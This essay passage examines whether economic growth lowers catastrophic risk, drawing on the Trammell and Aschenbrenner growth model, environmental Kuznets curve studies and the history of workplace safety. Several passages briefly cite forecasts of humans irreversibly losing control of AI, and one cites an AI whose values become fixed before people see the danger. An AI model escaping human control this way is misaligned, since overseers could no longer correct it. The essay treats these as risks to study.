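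Slowing down might also help by giving people time to learn, but the planner in this model learns nothing by waiting. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, also separates the two kinds of risk and agrees that slower development prolongs state risk without reducing transition risk. But in Gan's model, safety research builds up knowledge that protects against every later system. Gan starts from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which developing AI at full speed for 18 months carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible loss of human control. If a company first devotes its computing power to safety and then follows the original path up to a year late, the chance can fall to 8 percent. This requires safety research to be productive enough, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured whether it is. Still, whether a year's delay is very valuable or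 harmful depends on whether people in the model can use it to learn.

### From the first draft to the risk-minimising growth rate

The argument has changed considerably since Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft. In that version, society divided its scientists and workers between producing consumer goods and producing safety, and the hazard rate depended on how much of each it produced. As people got richer, they moved researchers into safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this a "pivot to safety" and notes that an earlier model by Jones has one too. In Jones's model, growth competes with safety for the same inventors but isn't itself bad. Aschenbrenner added the less intuitive claim that faster growth could be worth its higher annual risks because it brought the pivot forward.

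The 2024 paper removed scientists from the model. Technology now advances by itself, and the planner chooses only how much to sacrifice for safety. The paper's claim also narrowed during that year. An early abstract said that accelerating technological development typically lowers the risk that a catastrophe ever occurs. A later one limited the claim to a "sector-neutral acceleration", in which every technology speeds up together. That limit matters because AI could make viruses easier to design years before it makes vaccines quicker to produce.

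In December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner shifted from asking whether acceleration lowers risk to asking which rate of growth minimises it. They expect that rate to be above zero and possibly high. Below it, faster growth involves no trade-off between consumption and safety. They also gave more prominence to technologies that reduce danger directly, alongside the effect of wealth. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary, quotes a passage from the paper on the case where transition risk rises more than in proportion to the pace of experiments (ζ > 1). Faster growth then reduces state risk but increases transition risk, so growing as fast as possible may no longer be safest. The safest rate is still above zero if existing technology poses any danger.

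Suppose, as an invented example, that getting through the next stage of technology carries a state risk of 2 percent divided by the growth rate in percent, and a transition risk of 0.5 percent multiplied by that rate. The total risk is 2.5 percent at 1 percent growth, falls to its minimum of 2 percent at 2 percent growth, and is 5.2 percent at 10 percent growth. Stagnation is the worst choice, as the authors say, but an economy growing at 10 percent would be much safer if it slowed to 2 percent.

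A positive risk-minimising rate rules out stopping for ever, but the model can't show whether AI is now developing faster or slower than that rate without estimates of how state risk and transition risk compare. 2PM's conclusion that people should express caution by steering and "not in braking" therefore doesn't follow from the paper. The politician and economist Andrew Leigh is more careful. His lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026) cites a version of the paper dated January 2026 as showing that faster growth can raise or lower the risk, depending on how it affects protection.

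### Is the planner doing all the work?

According to *Summary*, Thorstad thought the Kuznets curve was the best argument for a temporary period of danger, though he objected that the 2020 draft tied risk to consumption. If people can become dangerous without consuming more, caring less and less about extra consumption won't protect them.

The older approach has some merit because the design of a nuclear weapon kills nobody until someone builds it, so what a society produces may matter more than what it knows. The later model avoids the objection but has a related problem. In that model, giving up enough consumption always reduces the danger to any level the planner wants. This is reasonable for a chemical plant, which a government can close, but less reasonable for knowledge that a small group could use in secret, because the rest of society could give up a great deal and remain exposed.

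Carl Shulman, who writes on existential risk, made a broader objection in the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. He thought the model left out most of the problem because it treated humanity as deciding together how much danger to accept. Real governments bear only part of the harm they cause, compete with rivals and are run by politicians who think about the next election. Shulman argued that if people had solved those problems, they could already have very low risk and high consumption, and that getting richer would not solve the problems for them. Another participant agreed and thought readers were treating a simple model as much stronger evidence than it was.

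The model's equations give a rough idea of how much this objection matters. Suppose the decision-maker counts only a fifth of the benefits of safety, as a country with a fifth of the world's people might if it ignored everyone else. With the simulation's values, caution then begins about 54 years later. The hazard rate peaks at about 0.5 percent a year instead of 0.18 percent, and the probability of long-run survival falls from 65 percent to about 25 percent. That is a terrible result, but the hazard rate still falls eventually, and faster growth still makes the decline start sooner. The model's main conclusion therefore holds even if the decision-maker ignores a constant share of the harm.

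This conclusion depends on governments giving up more for safety as they get richer, and rivalry between them could overturn it. If each government fears that a rival will take the lead, x may stay near 1 at any level of wealth. The hazard rate then rises with technology forever, and catastrophe is certain. The paper also includes an example in which safety improves on a fixed timetable, regardless of technological progress. In that case, acceleration can reduce the chance of survival to zero.

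Leigh describes another way markets could cause safety to lag. Companies have strong reasons to develop dangerous capabilities, because they bring profit or strategic advantage, while much of the benefit of defensive work goes to rivals and future generations. Growth led by private companies may therefore favour dangerous capabilities from the start. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, criticises the model on similar grounds, for treating technology as a single thing that can only speed up or slow down. In Gan's version of the AI Futures Project scenario, moving computing power from customers to safety research, without delaying any advance in AI, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 51 percent. These figures rest on a forecasting group's judgments, but they suggest that the direction of technology may matter far more than its speed.

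Growiec and Prettner accept that people who notice a growing risk of extinction would put more effort into safety, unless something such as a lack of coordination stopped them. But they argue that this response may never come if an advanced AI system's values become fixed before people understand the danger. The model leaves out this possibility because its planner always knows the hazard rate and can always change course.

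Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede much of this. They say their policy results hold only if governments weigh consumption against safety, or eventually will. They also cite work by Shulman and the philosopher Elliott Thornley arguing that the actual response to existential risk is far from optimal, even for people who care little about the distant future. Regulation is one of the main things that x stands for, and a society that never lowered x would not survive.

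They differ from their critics over who has to prove what. They argue that slowing technology can reduce cumulative risk only if a policy failure is "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of getting rich sooner, though they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that transition risk is an exception. For state risk, the disagreement is about how governments have behaved when growth created new dangers. The authors call for research on how regulation of risky technologies goes wrong.

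## Which pollutants fell as countries grew rich, and why

Pollution is the best-recorded danger of economic growth, so it is a good way to check how governments behaved as their citizens got richer. Smoky air and unsafe water became less common at fairly low incomes, sulphur dioxide took longer to fall, and global carbon dioxide emissions are still rising. Economists have separated the causes with some care for American factories, and found that most of the improvement there came from regulation.

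### How economists find a turning point

Most studies of the environmental Kuznets curve fit the same equation to data from many countries and years. Stern sets it out:

log pollution = country effect + year effect + b1 × log income + b2 × (log income)² + error

The country effect captures lasting differences, such as large coal deposits. The year effect captures changes that reach every country at once, such as a jump in the oil price. If b1 is positive and b2 is negative, pollution rises with income at first and later falls. It peaks at:

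turning point = exp(−b1 ÷ 2b2)

With b1 = 5 and b2 = −0.25, the turning point is about $22,000 per person. Changing b2 to −0.27 lowers it to about $10,500. At an income of $15,000 per person, another 1 percent of income raises pollution by 0.19 percent with the first b2 and lowers it by 0.19 percent with the second. An 8 percent change in b2 can therefore reverse the advice to a government.

In practice, errors in b1 and b2 partly offset each other, but the turning point is still very uncertain. For example, Stern reports a turning point of $7,018 for fine particles, with a standard error of $5,414.

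The choice of countries matters even more. Stern and Common put the turning point for sulphur dioxide emissions above $100,000 when they used countries at all income levels, but at $9,000 when they used only members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

Income and pollution also both drift over decades, and two drifting series can look connected when they aren't. Researchers cited by Stern generated unrelated random series and still found a "Kuznets curve" in 40 percent of cases. Unless b2 is exactly zero, the fitted curve always turns somewhere, though possibly at an income no country will ever reach. One study of carbon dioxide claimed conclusive evidence of a curve, but its average turning point was $378,000.

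### From smoke to carbon dioxide

Some studies measure concentrations, meaning how much of a pollutant is in the air or water at a given place. Others measure emissions, the total amount released. Early in a country's development, factories and people crowd into a few cities, and later they spread out, so city air can get cleaner even while national emissions rise.

*A Meta-Analysis of Environmental Kuznets Curve Studies* (Cavlovic, Baker and colleagues, 2000) pooled 121 estimates from 25 studies and predicted a turning point for each of 11 pollutants, after adjusting for differences in method. The table compares these predictions with the results of individual studies, including Grossman and Krueger's original 1991 paper, Selden and Song's 1994 study of emissions, and Shafik's research behind the World Bank's 1992 report. The figures use dollars of different years, so only large differences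 between them matter.

| Pollutant | Individual studies | Turning point predicted by Cavlovic and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke in city air | 1991 paper: peaks at $4,000–5,000 | $4,860 |
| Particulates | 1991 paper: concentrations fall even at low incomes. Stern: fine-particle concentrations peak at $7,018. Selden and Song: emissions peak at $12,275 | $6,075 |
| Sulphur dioxide concentrations | 1991 paper: peak at $4,000–5,000 | $18,925, combined with emissions |
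| Sulphur dioxide emissions | Selden and Song: peak at $10,391. Stern: peak at $101,000 | $18,925, combined with concentrations |
| Carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides | Selden and Song: emissions peak at $7,114 and $13,383 | $30,840 |
| Unsafe water and poor sanitation | Shafik: decline as income rises | $6,180 |
| River pollution | Grossman and Krueger: most measures peak below $8,000. Shafik: keeps getting worse | $6,515 |
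| Municipal waste | Shafik: keeps rising | No estimate |
| Deforestation | Shafik: no relation to income | $4,940 |
| Hazardous waste | No individual study listed | $44,610 |
| Carbon dioxide | Shafik: keeps rising. Stern: peaks at $2.6 million | $199,345 |

The World Bank's hopeful message in 1992 rested on research in which waste and carbon dioxide rose at every level of income.

The dollar amounts in the right-hand column are rough. A second statistical method raised the prediction for smoke from $4,860 to $27,605 and for deforestation from $4,940 to $20,130. But both methods put carbon dioxide far above everything else, hazardous waste second, and particulates, sanitation and water pollution below $7,000.

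Estimated turning points also vary widely with method. The coefficients imply that studies of emissions find turning points about four times as high as studies of concentrations. Studies that use only rich countries find turning points about an eighth as high as the rest. Much of the early optimism came from data on concentrations in city air, in a sample weighted towards rich countries, the combination most likely to give a low turning point.

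*Economic growth and environmental quality*, a larger meta-analysis of 588 estimates, also found that data and method affect whether a curve appears. It found no support for a curve for greenhouse gases.

### The dispute over carbon dioxide

Stern reports how growth in carbon dioxide emissions related to growth in income in 134 countries between 1971 and 2010, allowing for each country's starting point, climate, fossil fuel reserves and other traits. At an average income, each extra 1 percent of income came with 0.89 percent more emissions. The effect shrank as countries got richer, but would have reached zero only at an income of $2.6 million per person.

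Bettarelli, Furceri and colleagues disagree in *Economic development, carbon emissions and climate policies* (2025). They applied the standard equation to 191 countries between 1989 and 2022 and found a turning point at about $25,000. When they analyzed each country separately, they found turning points of $35,000 to $50,000 for advanced economies and $5,000 to $18,000 for emerging ones. China and India had not yet reached theirs. Bruegel, the think tank that published the study, concludes in its summary, *Yes, there is an Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2025), that countries "should not sacrifice development goals for environmental ones".

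Emissions per person have fallen in many rich countries while incomes rose. In the United States, the steep decline began in the early 2000s. Researchers disagree about whether higher incomes caused these declines.

If Stern's estimate of 0.89 is right and income grows by 2 percent a year, growth adds about 1.8 percent a year to emissions. If cleaner technology and stricter policy cut them by 3 percent a year, emissions fall by 1.2 percent a year, even though growth still pushes them up. Someone looking only at income and emissions would see a rich country getting cleaner as it gets richer.

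The standard equation can produce this error. Its year effect is the same for every country, so if clean technology reaches rich countries first, the equation attributes the resulting fall in pollution to income. The country-by-country turning points are even more prone to this error because Bettarelli and colleagues left out the year effects when they estimated them, so any fall in pollution over time in a growing economy looks like a result of growth.

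One of their own results points the same way. When they looked only at the 39 advanced economies, the curve flattened somewhat but did not clearly turn down, although emissions per person in those countries as a group had been falling for more than a decade. The year effects probably absorbed a decline that the rich countries shared. If so, the decline had more to do with the period than with how rich each country was.

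Researchers also disagree about the shape of the equation. Sorge and Neumann (2020), in *Beyond the inverted U-shape*, studied 69 countries between 1971 and 2014 and argued that the usual equation is heavily biased towards finding a rise and fall. When they added a third income term, which lets the curve bend twice, emissions rose, fell and rose again in the full sample. They found no simple rise and fall in any income group. Bettarelli and colleagues also tried a third term but found no second bend. The two studies cover different countries and years, so neither result rules out the other.

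Work published in 2026 has not ended the disagreement. *Revisiting Ecological Modernization Theory and the Environmental Kuznets Curve* (2026) covers 1990 to 2020 and finds a turning point at about $43,700. Like Bettarelli and colleagues' study, it uses a fairly standard regression with country effects.

In *A Dynamic Nonlinear Panel Decomposition Model for the Global Environmental Kuznets Curve*, Amoroso, García-Martos and Koopman (2026) first fitted a conventional model, with fixed country effects and a common curve, to 15 large economies between 1980 and 2019. In most of the countries, the part of emissions that the model left unexplained kept drifting, a sign that the apparent relationship between income and emissions may be spurious. They then let each country's emissions drift for reasons unrelated to income and still found a curve, with emissions peaking at an income of about $38,000.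 In their preferred version, the peak comes at about $30,000 in Europe and $44,000 elsewhere.

This is the best recent evidence that carbon emissions rise and then fall as income grows, but the method partly assumes that result. The formula subtracts one S-shaped curve from another, so it produces a rise and a fall whenever the growth effect starts at a lower income than the green effect. The researchers also had to limit how far emissions could drift. Without the limit, the model fitted the data better, but the drift explained almost everything and they could no longer separate a curve from it.

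Yenihan, Çolak and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Income*, report a turning point of only $4,628 for 128 countries. This figure isn't comparable with the $25,000 because their equation holds energy use constant, and using more energy is one of the main ways growth raises emissions. When they divided the countries into groups, they found a curve only among the 37 least industrialised. They conclude that environmental recovery is "not an automatic outcome" of rising income.

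Castle and Hendry (2026), in *The 'climate Kuznets curve'*, reject the whole approach. They argue that emissions come from burning fossil fuels, and that an economy run entirely on clean electricity could grow without emitting more. Using British data, they show that the relationship between income and emissions has changed over time. If they are right, there is no stable income level at which other countries can expect their emissions to start falling. Their argument also weakens the case for cutting emissions by shrinking the economy.

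Policy explains some of the differences between countries. Bettarelli and colleagues measured each country's average carbon price over the whole period, counting both taxes and tradable permits. In a country of average income, a 1 percent rise in income normally added 1.41 percent to emissions. Where policy was one standard deviation stricter, it added 1.07 percent. Among the strictest quarter of countries that priced carbon at all, the link between income and emissions roughly disappeared. Strict here meant a tax of only about $6 a tonne. Carbon taxes had more effect than emissions limits did.

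Each country has a single average score, so this result compares strict countries with lax ones and can't show what happened when a country tightened its rules. Strict countries may also have started with more hydropower or less heavy industry. Still, if a fairly low carbon price is associated with such a different curve, income alone predicts a country's emissions poorly.

Whatever individual countries have achieved, the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are still rising. They reached a record 38.1 billion tonnes in 2025, 1.1 percent more than the year before, according to figures quoted in Thakuri's *Economic growth and carbon emissions*.

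### What made pollution fall

Dasgupta, Laplante and colleagues (2002), in *Confronting the Environmental Kuznets Curve*, give the usual explanation for why pollution eventually falls as incomes rise: the leading industries become cleaner, people value the environment more and regulators become more effective.

To find out which of these matters most, economists divide the change in pollution into three effects. The scale effect is the extra pollution from producing more of everything. The composition effect comes from a change in what a country produces, such as less steel and more banking. The technique effect comes from making the same things with less pollution. Suppose output doubles, a shift towards cleaner industries cuts pollution per dollar of output by 20 percent, and better methods then halve it. Total pollution is 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 times its old level, a fall of 20 percent.

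Shapiro and Walker (2018), in *Why is Pollution from U.S. Manufacturing Declining*, applied this approach to American factories. Between 1990 and 2008, the factories' emissions of common air pollutants fell by 60 percent while output grew substantially. The fall came from releasing less pollution per unit of the same narrowly defined products, and almost none of it from changes in what the factories made. Because output grew, pollution per unit must have fallen by more than 60 percent. If output had grown by a third, for example, it would have had to fall by 70 percent.

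Factories might have become cleaner because of new rules, better technology or foreign competition. To separate these causes, Shapiro and Walker built a model of trade and pollution and estimated it with records from individual plants. They calculated the pollution tax that would have led firms to behave as they did, and found that it had doubled. Changes in regulation explained most of the fall in emissions, while productivity and trade explained much less. In an earlier version, Shapiro and Walker (2015) attributed 75 percent or more of the fall to regulation.

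They inferred the tax from how firms behaved, so they could have counted anything else that made firms clean up, such as fear of lawsuits, as regulation. The study also covers only manufacturing, so it can't detect a shift from factories to services. That shift may matter a great deal over longer periods. *The rise and fall of fossil fuels* (2025) attributes about two-thirds of the rise and fall in emissions per unit of output to structural change in the economy. But Stern's review of studies that separate the effects finds that, on average, changes in the mix of industries matter less than changes in technique, especially those aimed directly at cutting pollution.

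Cleaner production techniques can take decades to offset the pollution added by economic growth. In the United States, emissions of sulphur dioxide, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds per dollar of output started falling about 25 years before total emissions peaked, according to *The Green Solow Model*. For nitrogen oxides, the gap was about 50 years. During those decades, an official could truthfully have reported that industry was getting cleaner, even though total emissions were rising.

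#### Did rich countries export their pollution?

A pollution haven is a country whose weak environmental rules attract dirty industry. If rich countries became cleaner mainly by moving their factories to pollution havens, the curve would give us no reason to expect today's poor countries to become cleaner as they grow rich, because they would have nowhere to send their own factories.

Stricter rules in a rich country can move pollution to a poorer one. After the United States tightened its standard for lead in the air in 2009, exports of used car batteries to Mexico rose fourfold. More babies born near the Mexican recycling plants were underweight.

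But moving dirty industry abroad explains little of the overall improvement. Stern concludes that it played a weak role, if any, in cutting emissions in developed countries. Shapiro and Walker's results agree. If American factories had simply stopped making the dirtiest products, their mix of products would have changed, but such changes explain little of the fall in their emissions.

Some figures seem to suggest that trade played a larger role. Rich countries import goods whose production emits a lot of carbon, and the emissions data used by Bettarelli and colleagues leave those imports out. Stern notes that this doesn't prove rich countries moved their pollution abroad, because poorer countries often use dirtier methods to make the same goods. The meta-analysis by Cavlovic and colleagues provides stronger evidence, since studies that allow for trade find turning points almost four times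 as high. So trade may make the curve look better than it is, even if it didn't cause most of the clean-up at home.

#### Did wealth bring the regulation?

The argument that growth leads to safety holds only if wealth led to the pollution rules. Shapiro and Walker show that regulation reduced pollution, but not why the United States regulated. A richer public may have demanded it, as Grossman and Krueger suggested. Scientists may also have learned more about the damage, or activists may have become better organised.

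Countries have often acted on pollution while still poor. Stern notes that evidence from developing countries contradicts models that assume a country has no environmental policy until its income reaches a threshold. He finds that developing countries tend to adopt cleaner technology after fairly short delays. Many of them had little lead in their petrol by the early 1990s, for example. Poor countries can copy a rule or device that a rich country has paid to develop, so they get some of the benefit of that country's wealth.

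Political institutions also affect the outcome. Bettarelli and colleagues cite a study of 30 countries which found that pollution followed a better path where governments were more efficient and less corrupt. But another study they cite found that political freedom worsened the effect of growth on carbon emissions, possibly because industries were freer to lobby against regulation.

Some of the largest falls in carbon emissions had little to do with public demand for a safer climate. Amoroso and colleagues point to France's nuclear programme, Britain's switch from coal to gas and the restructuring of East German industry, none of which they regard as a response to green policy. Burke argues more generally, in *Climbing the electricity ladder generates carbon Kuznets curve downturns*, that countries cut their emissions by moving to nuclear power and modern renewables. Britain burned 221 million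 tonnes of coal in 1956 and just under 1 million in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UK emissions fall 2.4% in 2025 as coal hits 400-year low*. Britain grew richer over those seven decades, but it also needed other sources of energy to replace coal.

### Local harms fell first

The pollutants that fell at low incomes were noticeable and local. People could see smoke, and bad water made them ill within days. When a city dealt with either problem, its own residents got the benefit. According to Cavlovic and colleagues, Selden and Song also thought that local pollution was cheaper to cut.

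Carbon dioxide is the opposite in each respect. It is invisible, and most of its damage comes decades later. A country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but shares the benefit with the whole world. Passing the turning point also does not yet make anyone safer from a harm that accumulates. When emissions first start to fall, the amount of carbon dioxide in the air is still rising, and the planet keeps warming until emissions are close to zero.

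Sulphur dioxide is an intermediate case because it is colourless and damages health locally but also drifts across borders. An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dates the view that it needed controlling to about 1950, around the time severe air pollution killed people in Donora, Pennsylvania, in 1948 and in London in 1952. People had regarded smoke as a pollutant since at least the start of the twentieth century, and Pittsburgh had made good progress against it well before the federal government stepped in. Americans came to object to sulphur dioxide more because they learned what it did than because they got richer.

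There are too few pollutants to tell how much each feature matters. Carbon dioxide is invisible and expensive to cut, and its harm is global and delayed. Any one of these features might be enough to explain its high turning point.

Two kinds of waste also break the pattern. Municipal waste is local and visible, yet it rises with income. A city can satisfy its residents by taking their rubbish away, without reducing how much they throw out. Hazardous waste is local and dangerous but has a predicted turning point of $44,610. Cavlovic and colleagues cite research on American waste sites which found that the apparent improvement came partly from richer households moving away, which left the waste in place.

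#### Cheap substitutes

The theory of the curve gives cost an especially large role. In a simple version reviewed by Stern, two numbers decide whether pollution grows with the economy. One is γ, the curvature of utility. The other, σ, measures how easily producers can replace polluting inputs with clean ones. Pollution falls as the economy grows if:

γ > 1 ÷ σ

With γ = 1.5, pollution falls if σ is 1, because γ is greater than 1/σ. If clean substitutes are worse and σ is 0.5, pollution rises, because 1/σ is then 2. People have the same tastes and the same growing incomes in both cases. If γ and σ stay constant, pollution either always rises or always falls, so it can rise and then fall only if at least one of them changes. An invention that makes clean production easier could cause that change.

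The model assumes that polluters pay the full cost of the damage they do, which Stern finds implausible. In practice they often don't, so firms may not adopt a good substitute until a rule or a tax makes them.

#### Which pollutants does AI resemble?

*The Ups and Downs of the Environmental Kuznets Curve* suggests that when something people want has an unwanted side effect, the side effect may rise and then fall as incomes grow. AI fits that description, but its harms differ widely from one another, as smoke and carbon dioxide do.

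A medical AI system that gives patients the wrong dose is like smoke pollution. The system hurts identifiable people soon after a hospital starts using it. Their government can order the company to fix it, and the country's own patients benefit. The fix may cost little compared with what the system earns.

A hiring system that wrongly rejects older applicants is closer to sulphur dioxide. The harm is local, but each applicant sees only their own rejection and can't tell what caused it. Until somebody collects rejection rates by age, the public can't object and higher incomes do little to help.

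The most serious AI risks look more like carbon dioxide. If someone uses AI to design a dangerous virus, or developers lose control of a powerful system, the damage will cross borders. A country that restricts its own companies bears the losses from doing so, shares the benefit with everyone else and remains exposed to what other countries build. Some of the danger also accumulates, because a company can't recall the copies of a model once it has published it for anyone to download.

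The comparison with carbon isn't exact. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, while only a few companies build the most advanced AI, so an agreement to limit AI would have to bind far fewer parties. But scientists can measure carbon dioxide as it builds up, and its damage comes gradually. A loss of control over AI might come without any such measurements or a smaller disaster to learn from.

It is also unclear how cheaply anyone could cut these risks. Britain gave up coal once it had gas, nuclear power and wind. The equivalent for advanced AI would be a way to get most of the benefits without the danger, and a rich public can't demand that until someone invents it.

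## Whether wealth made work and roads safer

A factory worker can ask for more pay to do a dangerous job, and a driver can pay extra for a safer car, but people breathing polluted air can't make a similar bargain. So if wealth makes people safer without much help from government, it should do so at work and on the road.

### A century of deaths at work

Work in rich countries is far safer than it was a century ago. *Forgotten fatalities* (Roberts, Carter and colleagues, 2021) puts Britain's rate of fatal accidents at work at 26 per 100,000 workers in 1900 and 0.5 since 2010. The British safety regulator, HSE, counted 126 worker deaths in 2025/26, or 0.37 per 100,000. The American rate was 61 in 1913 (CDC, *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999*) and 3.3 in 2024 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2024*, 2026).

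The coal column below shows deaths divided by the number of miners, both from the yearly counts in *Coal Fatalities for 1900 Through 2025* by MSHA, the federal mine safety agency.

| Deaths per 100,000 workers | US coal miners | All US workers | All British workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900s | 362 | | 26 (1900) |
| 1910s | 339 | 61 (1913) | |
| 1920s | 292 | | 16 |
| 1930s | 233 | 37 (1933) | |
| 1940s | 236 | | 8.4 (late 1940s) |
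| 1950s | 153 | | |
| 1960s | 174 | | |
| 1970s | 78 | | 3.0 |
| 1980s | 46 | 7.5 (1980) | |
| 1990s | 33 | 4.3 (1995) | |
| 2000s | 27 | | |
| 2010s | 17 | | 0.5 |
| 2020s | 14 (to 2025) | 3.3 (2024) | 0.37 (2025/26) |

American agencies changed their methods several times, so small differences in the middle column mean little.

Railways and factories became safer too. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, reports 267 deaths per 100,000 American railway workers in 1889 and 250 in 1901, then a steady decline after 1910. In steelmaking, deaths per hour worked fell by two-thirds between 1910–13 and 1937–39. Between 1970 and 1976, deaths fell from 278 to 175 in British manufacturing and from 67 to 46 on British railways, according to Hansard (1978), the parliamentary record.

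Only part of this history looks like a Kuznets curve. In American soft-coal mines, the death rate rose from 252 per 100,000 in the early 1890s to 353 in the early 1900s, and the rate for all American coal miners peaked at 476 in 1907. The death rate in British mines was already falling, from 161 to 128. Nobody knows whether work in general became more dangerous as industry first grew, because hardly anyone kept records before the 1880s.

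The gap between the two countries counts against the idea that wealth brings safety. American workers earned high wages, yet soft-coal mining killed them at nearly three times the British rate. American coal was cheap and close to the surface, so owners used methods that produced a lot of coal per worker, with heavy blasting and little supervision. High wages also gave owners a reason to use labour-saving methods, which were often dangerous.

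Safety didn't follow income from decade to decade either. Injury rates in American manufacturing fell by 38 percent between 1926 and 1939, which included the Great Depression. They rose by about a quarter between 1960 and 1970, during an economic boom. Aldrich explains that in good times firms ran their plants at full capacity and hired many new workers, who were more likely to get hurt.

### What danger cost employers

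Higher incomes can make work safer without any law, because an employer who removes a danger no longer has to pay workers extra to face it.

Suppose a hazard in a mine kills one of its 1,000 workers each year. Costa and Kahn's estimates of the value of a statistical life imply that the owner would have to pay the workers about $1 million a year extra for taking this risk in 1940, and at least $4 million in 1980. A safety system that removed the hazard for $2 million a year would therefore save the owner money in 1980 but not in 1940.

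Employers pay somewhat more for dangerous work. A review on FindLaw, a legal reference site, cites an estimate that American workers facing significant risks of injury earned 5 to 8 percent more than blue-collar workers who didn't. But the pay gap only encourages employers to improve safety if workers know the risks and can find other jobs.

A change in the law provides better evidence that workers traded off money against danger. Around 1900, an American hurt at work had to sue his employer for compensation, and he usually lost if he had accepted the risk, if a fellow worker had caused the accident or if he was partly at fault. Only about half of the families of workers killed on the job received anything, and the average payment was about half a year's pay. Between 1911 and 1921, most states replaced these lawsuits with workers' compensation, which paid for every injury at a fixed rate.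 In New Jersey, the family of a worker killed on the job could then expect payments worth about two and a half years of his income.

Fishback and Kantor (2000), in *The Economic Impact of the Switch to Workers' Compensation*, compared wages across states and years as workers' compensation laws came in, allowing for workers' skills and business conditions. For each extra cent of expected benefit, hourly pay fell by 1.72 cents in coal mining and 1.04 cents in the lumber industry. Insuring that cent of benefit cost the employer about 1.67 cents, so coal miners in effect paid for their own insurance. Pay hardly changed in the unionised building trades. The coal and lumber estimates are rough, since a different form of the equation gives 2.50 and 0.69 cents, but in both versions coal and lumber workers gave up wages for protection.

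That bargain dealt with the money a family received after an accident. It is harder to tell whether the laws prevented accidents, but Aldrich thinks they started the long decline in deaths. After a federal liability law of 1908, the cost of a death to a railway rose from perhaps $200 to $2,000. Large firms soon began to guard their machines, hire safety engineers and look for hidden dangers. Small firms did much less, because they paid about the same insurance premium however many people they injured.

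The statistical studies that Fishback and Kantor review have more mixed results. One study of 26 states between 1900 and 1940 found that workers' compensation reduced deaths from machinery. A reanalysis with more control variables found smaller reductions, which could have been due to chance. A study of coal mining in 23 states between 1903 and 1930 found 28 percent more deaths under workers' compensation laws, after allowing for safety rules, mechanisation and strikes.

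Some of that increase may be better reporting. Fishback and Kantor's main explanation is that miners were paid by the ton and worked alone, often far from any supervisor. A mine foreman might need a whole day to visit 60 men, while a factory foreman could see as many in two hours. A miner could load more coal if he put off propping up the roof, and he was more willing to take that risk once he knew his family would be compensated if the roof fell. Mine owners found it cheaper to pay compensation for the extra deaths than to prevent them.

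*The Impact of Employers' Liability on 19th‐Century U.K. Coalmining Fatalities* (Veljanovski, 2021) likewise found little sign that Britain's liability laws of 1880 and 1897 changed death rates in coal mining, possibly because wages adjusted to offset them. Liability seems to have worked best where employers could prevent accidents cheaply, for instance by putting a guard over a blade.

Employers also influenced the laws and enforcement that resulted from political demand for safety. Fishback (2005), in *The Irony of Reform*, found that large coal companies kept safety rules narrow, pushed for rules that placed more of the burden on workers than on managers, and weakened enforcement. In 1902 most coal states budgeted less than $2 per miner for inspection, in 1967 prices. States where unions were stronger in 1880 tended to pass coal safety laws earlier. In manufacturing, states with larger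 factories regulated sooner, either because reformers overcame opposition from the big firms or because the big firms wanted to burden smaller rivals.

### Machines, inspectors and safer jobs

Some inventions made work both safer and more profitable. American brakemen used to step between moving freight cars to couple them, and in 1889 this killed 173 of every 100,000 trainmen. Automatic couplers and better air brakes made railways more productive, and companies began installing them after 1888. The Interstate Commerce Commission's first accident statistics, published soon afterwards, revealed how many trainmen were dying, and Congress made the equipment compulsory in 1893. By 1901 the coupling death rate had fallen by 55 percent. Later railway safety laws, which unions campaigned for, had little effect because they dealt with minor risks.

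Simple devices also mattered in mines. Murray and Silvestre, in *Small-scale technologies and European coal mine safety, 1850–1900*, emphasise improved safety lamps and ventilation, and find no role for electrification or mechanisation in that period.

American lawmakers paid most attention to mines after disasters. In December 1907 an explosion at Monongah, West Virginia, killed a reported 362 men and boys, and in 1910 Congress created the Bureau of Mines to study how to prevent such accidents. Fishback's *Underground accidents in the bituminous coal industry* reports that deaths in large accidents fell from 10.1 per 10 million hours worked in 1907 to 2.5 in 1917. Deaths in smaller accidents, which killed more miners in both years, fell only from 16.5 to 16.3. Neither the public nor the bureau had the same success in preventing roof falls, which killed miners a few at a time.

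The move from farms and factories to shops and offices explains part of the fall in the average death rate, and HSE gives it as one cause in a passage quoted in myosh's *UK key workplace safety statistics released by HSE*. But mining itself also became much safer. The figures of Roberts and colleagues imply about 24 deaths per 100,000 British coal miners in the 1970s, compared with Aldrich's 128 in the early 1900s. That is a fivefold fall, while the rate for all British workers fell almost ninefold. In the United States, the death rate in mining fell about thirteenfold between 1911–15 and 1996–97, nearly as much as the rate for all workers.

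Strict federal rules seem to have made American coal mines much safer. After decades of decline, the death rate rose in the 1960s. An act of 1969 set compulsory standards for all mines and gave inspectors much stronger powers, and the rate halved between 1966–70 and 1971–75. The Mine Safety and Health Administration's figures include office workers from 1973, which makes the later rates look lower, but the rate had already dropped by 45 percent in 1972. Other things may have changed in those years too, and there is no comparison group of unregulated mines.

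Random inspections give cleaner evidence. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 Californian workplaces that the state picked at random for inspection with 409 similar, eligible workplaces that it did not pick. Inspection cut injury rates by 9.4 percent (95 percent confidence interval 2.1 to 17.7 percent) and the cost of injuries by 26 percent. The study found no loss of jobs or sales.

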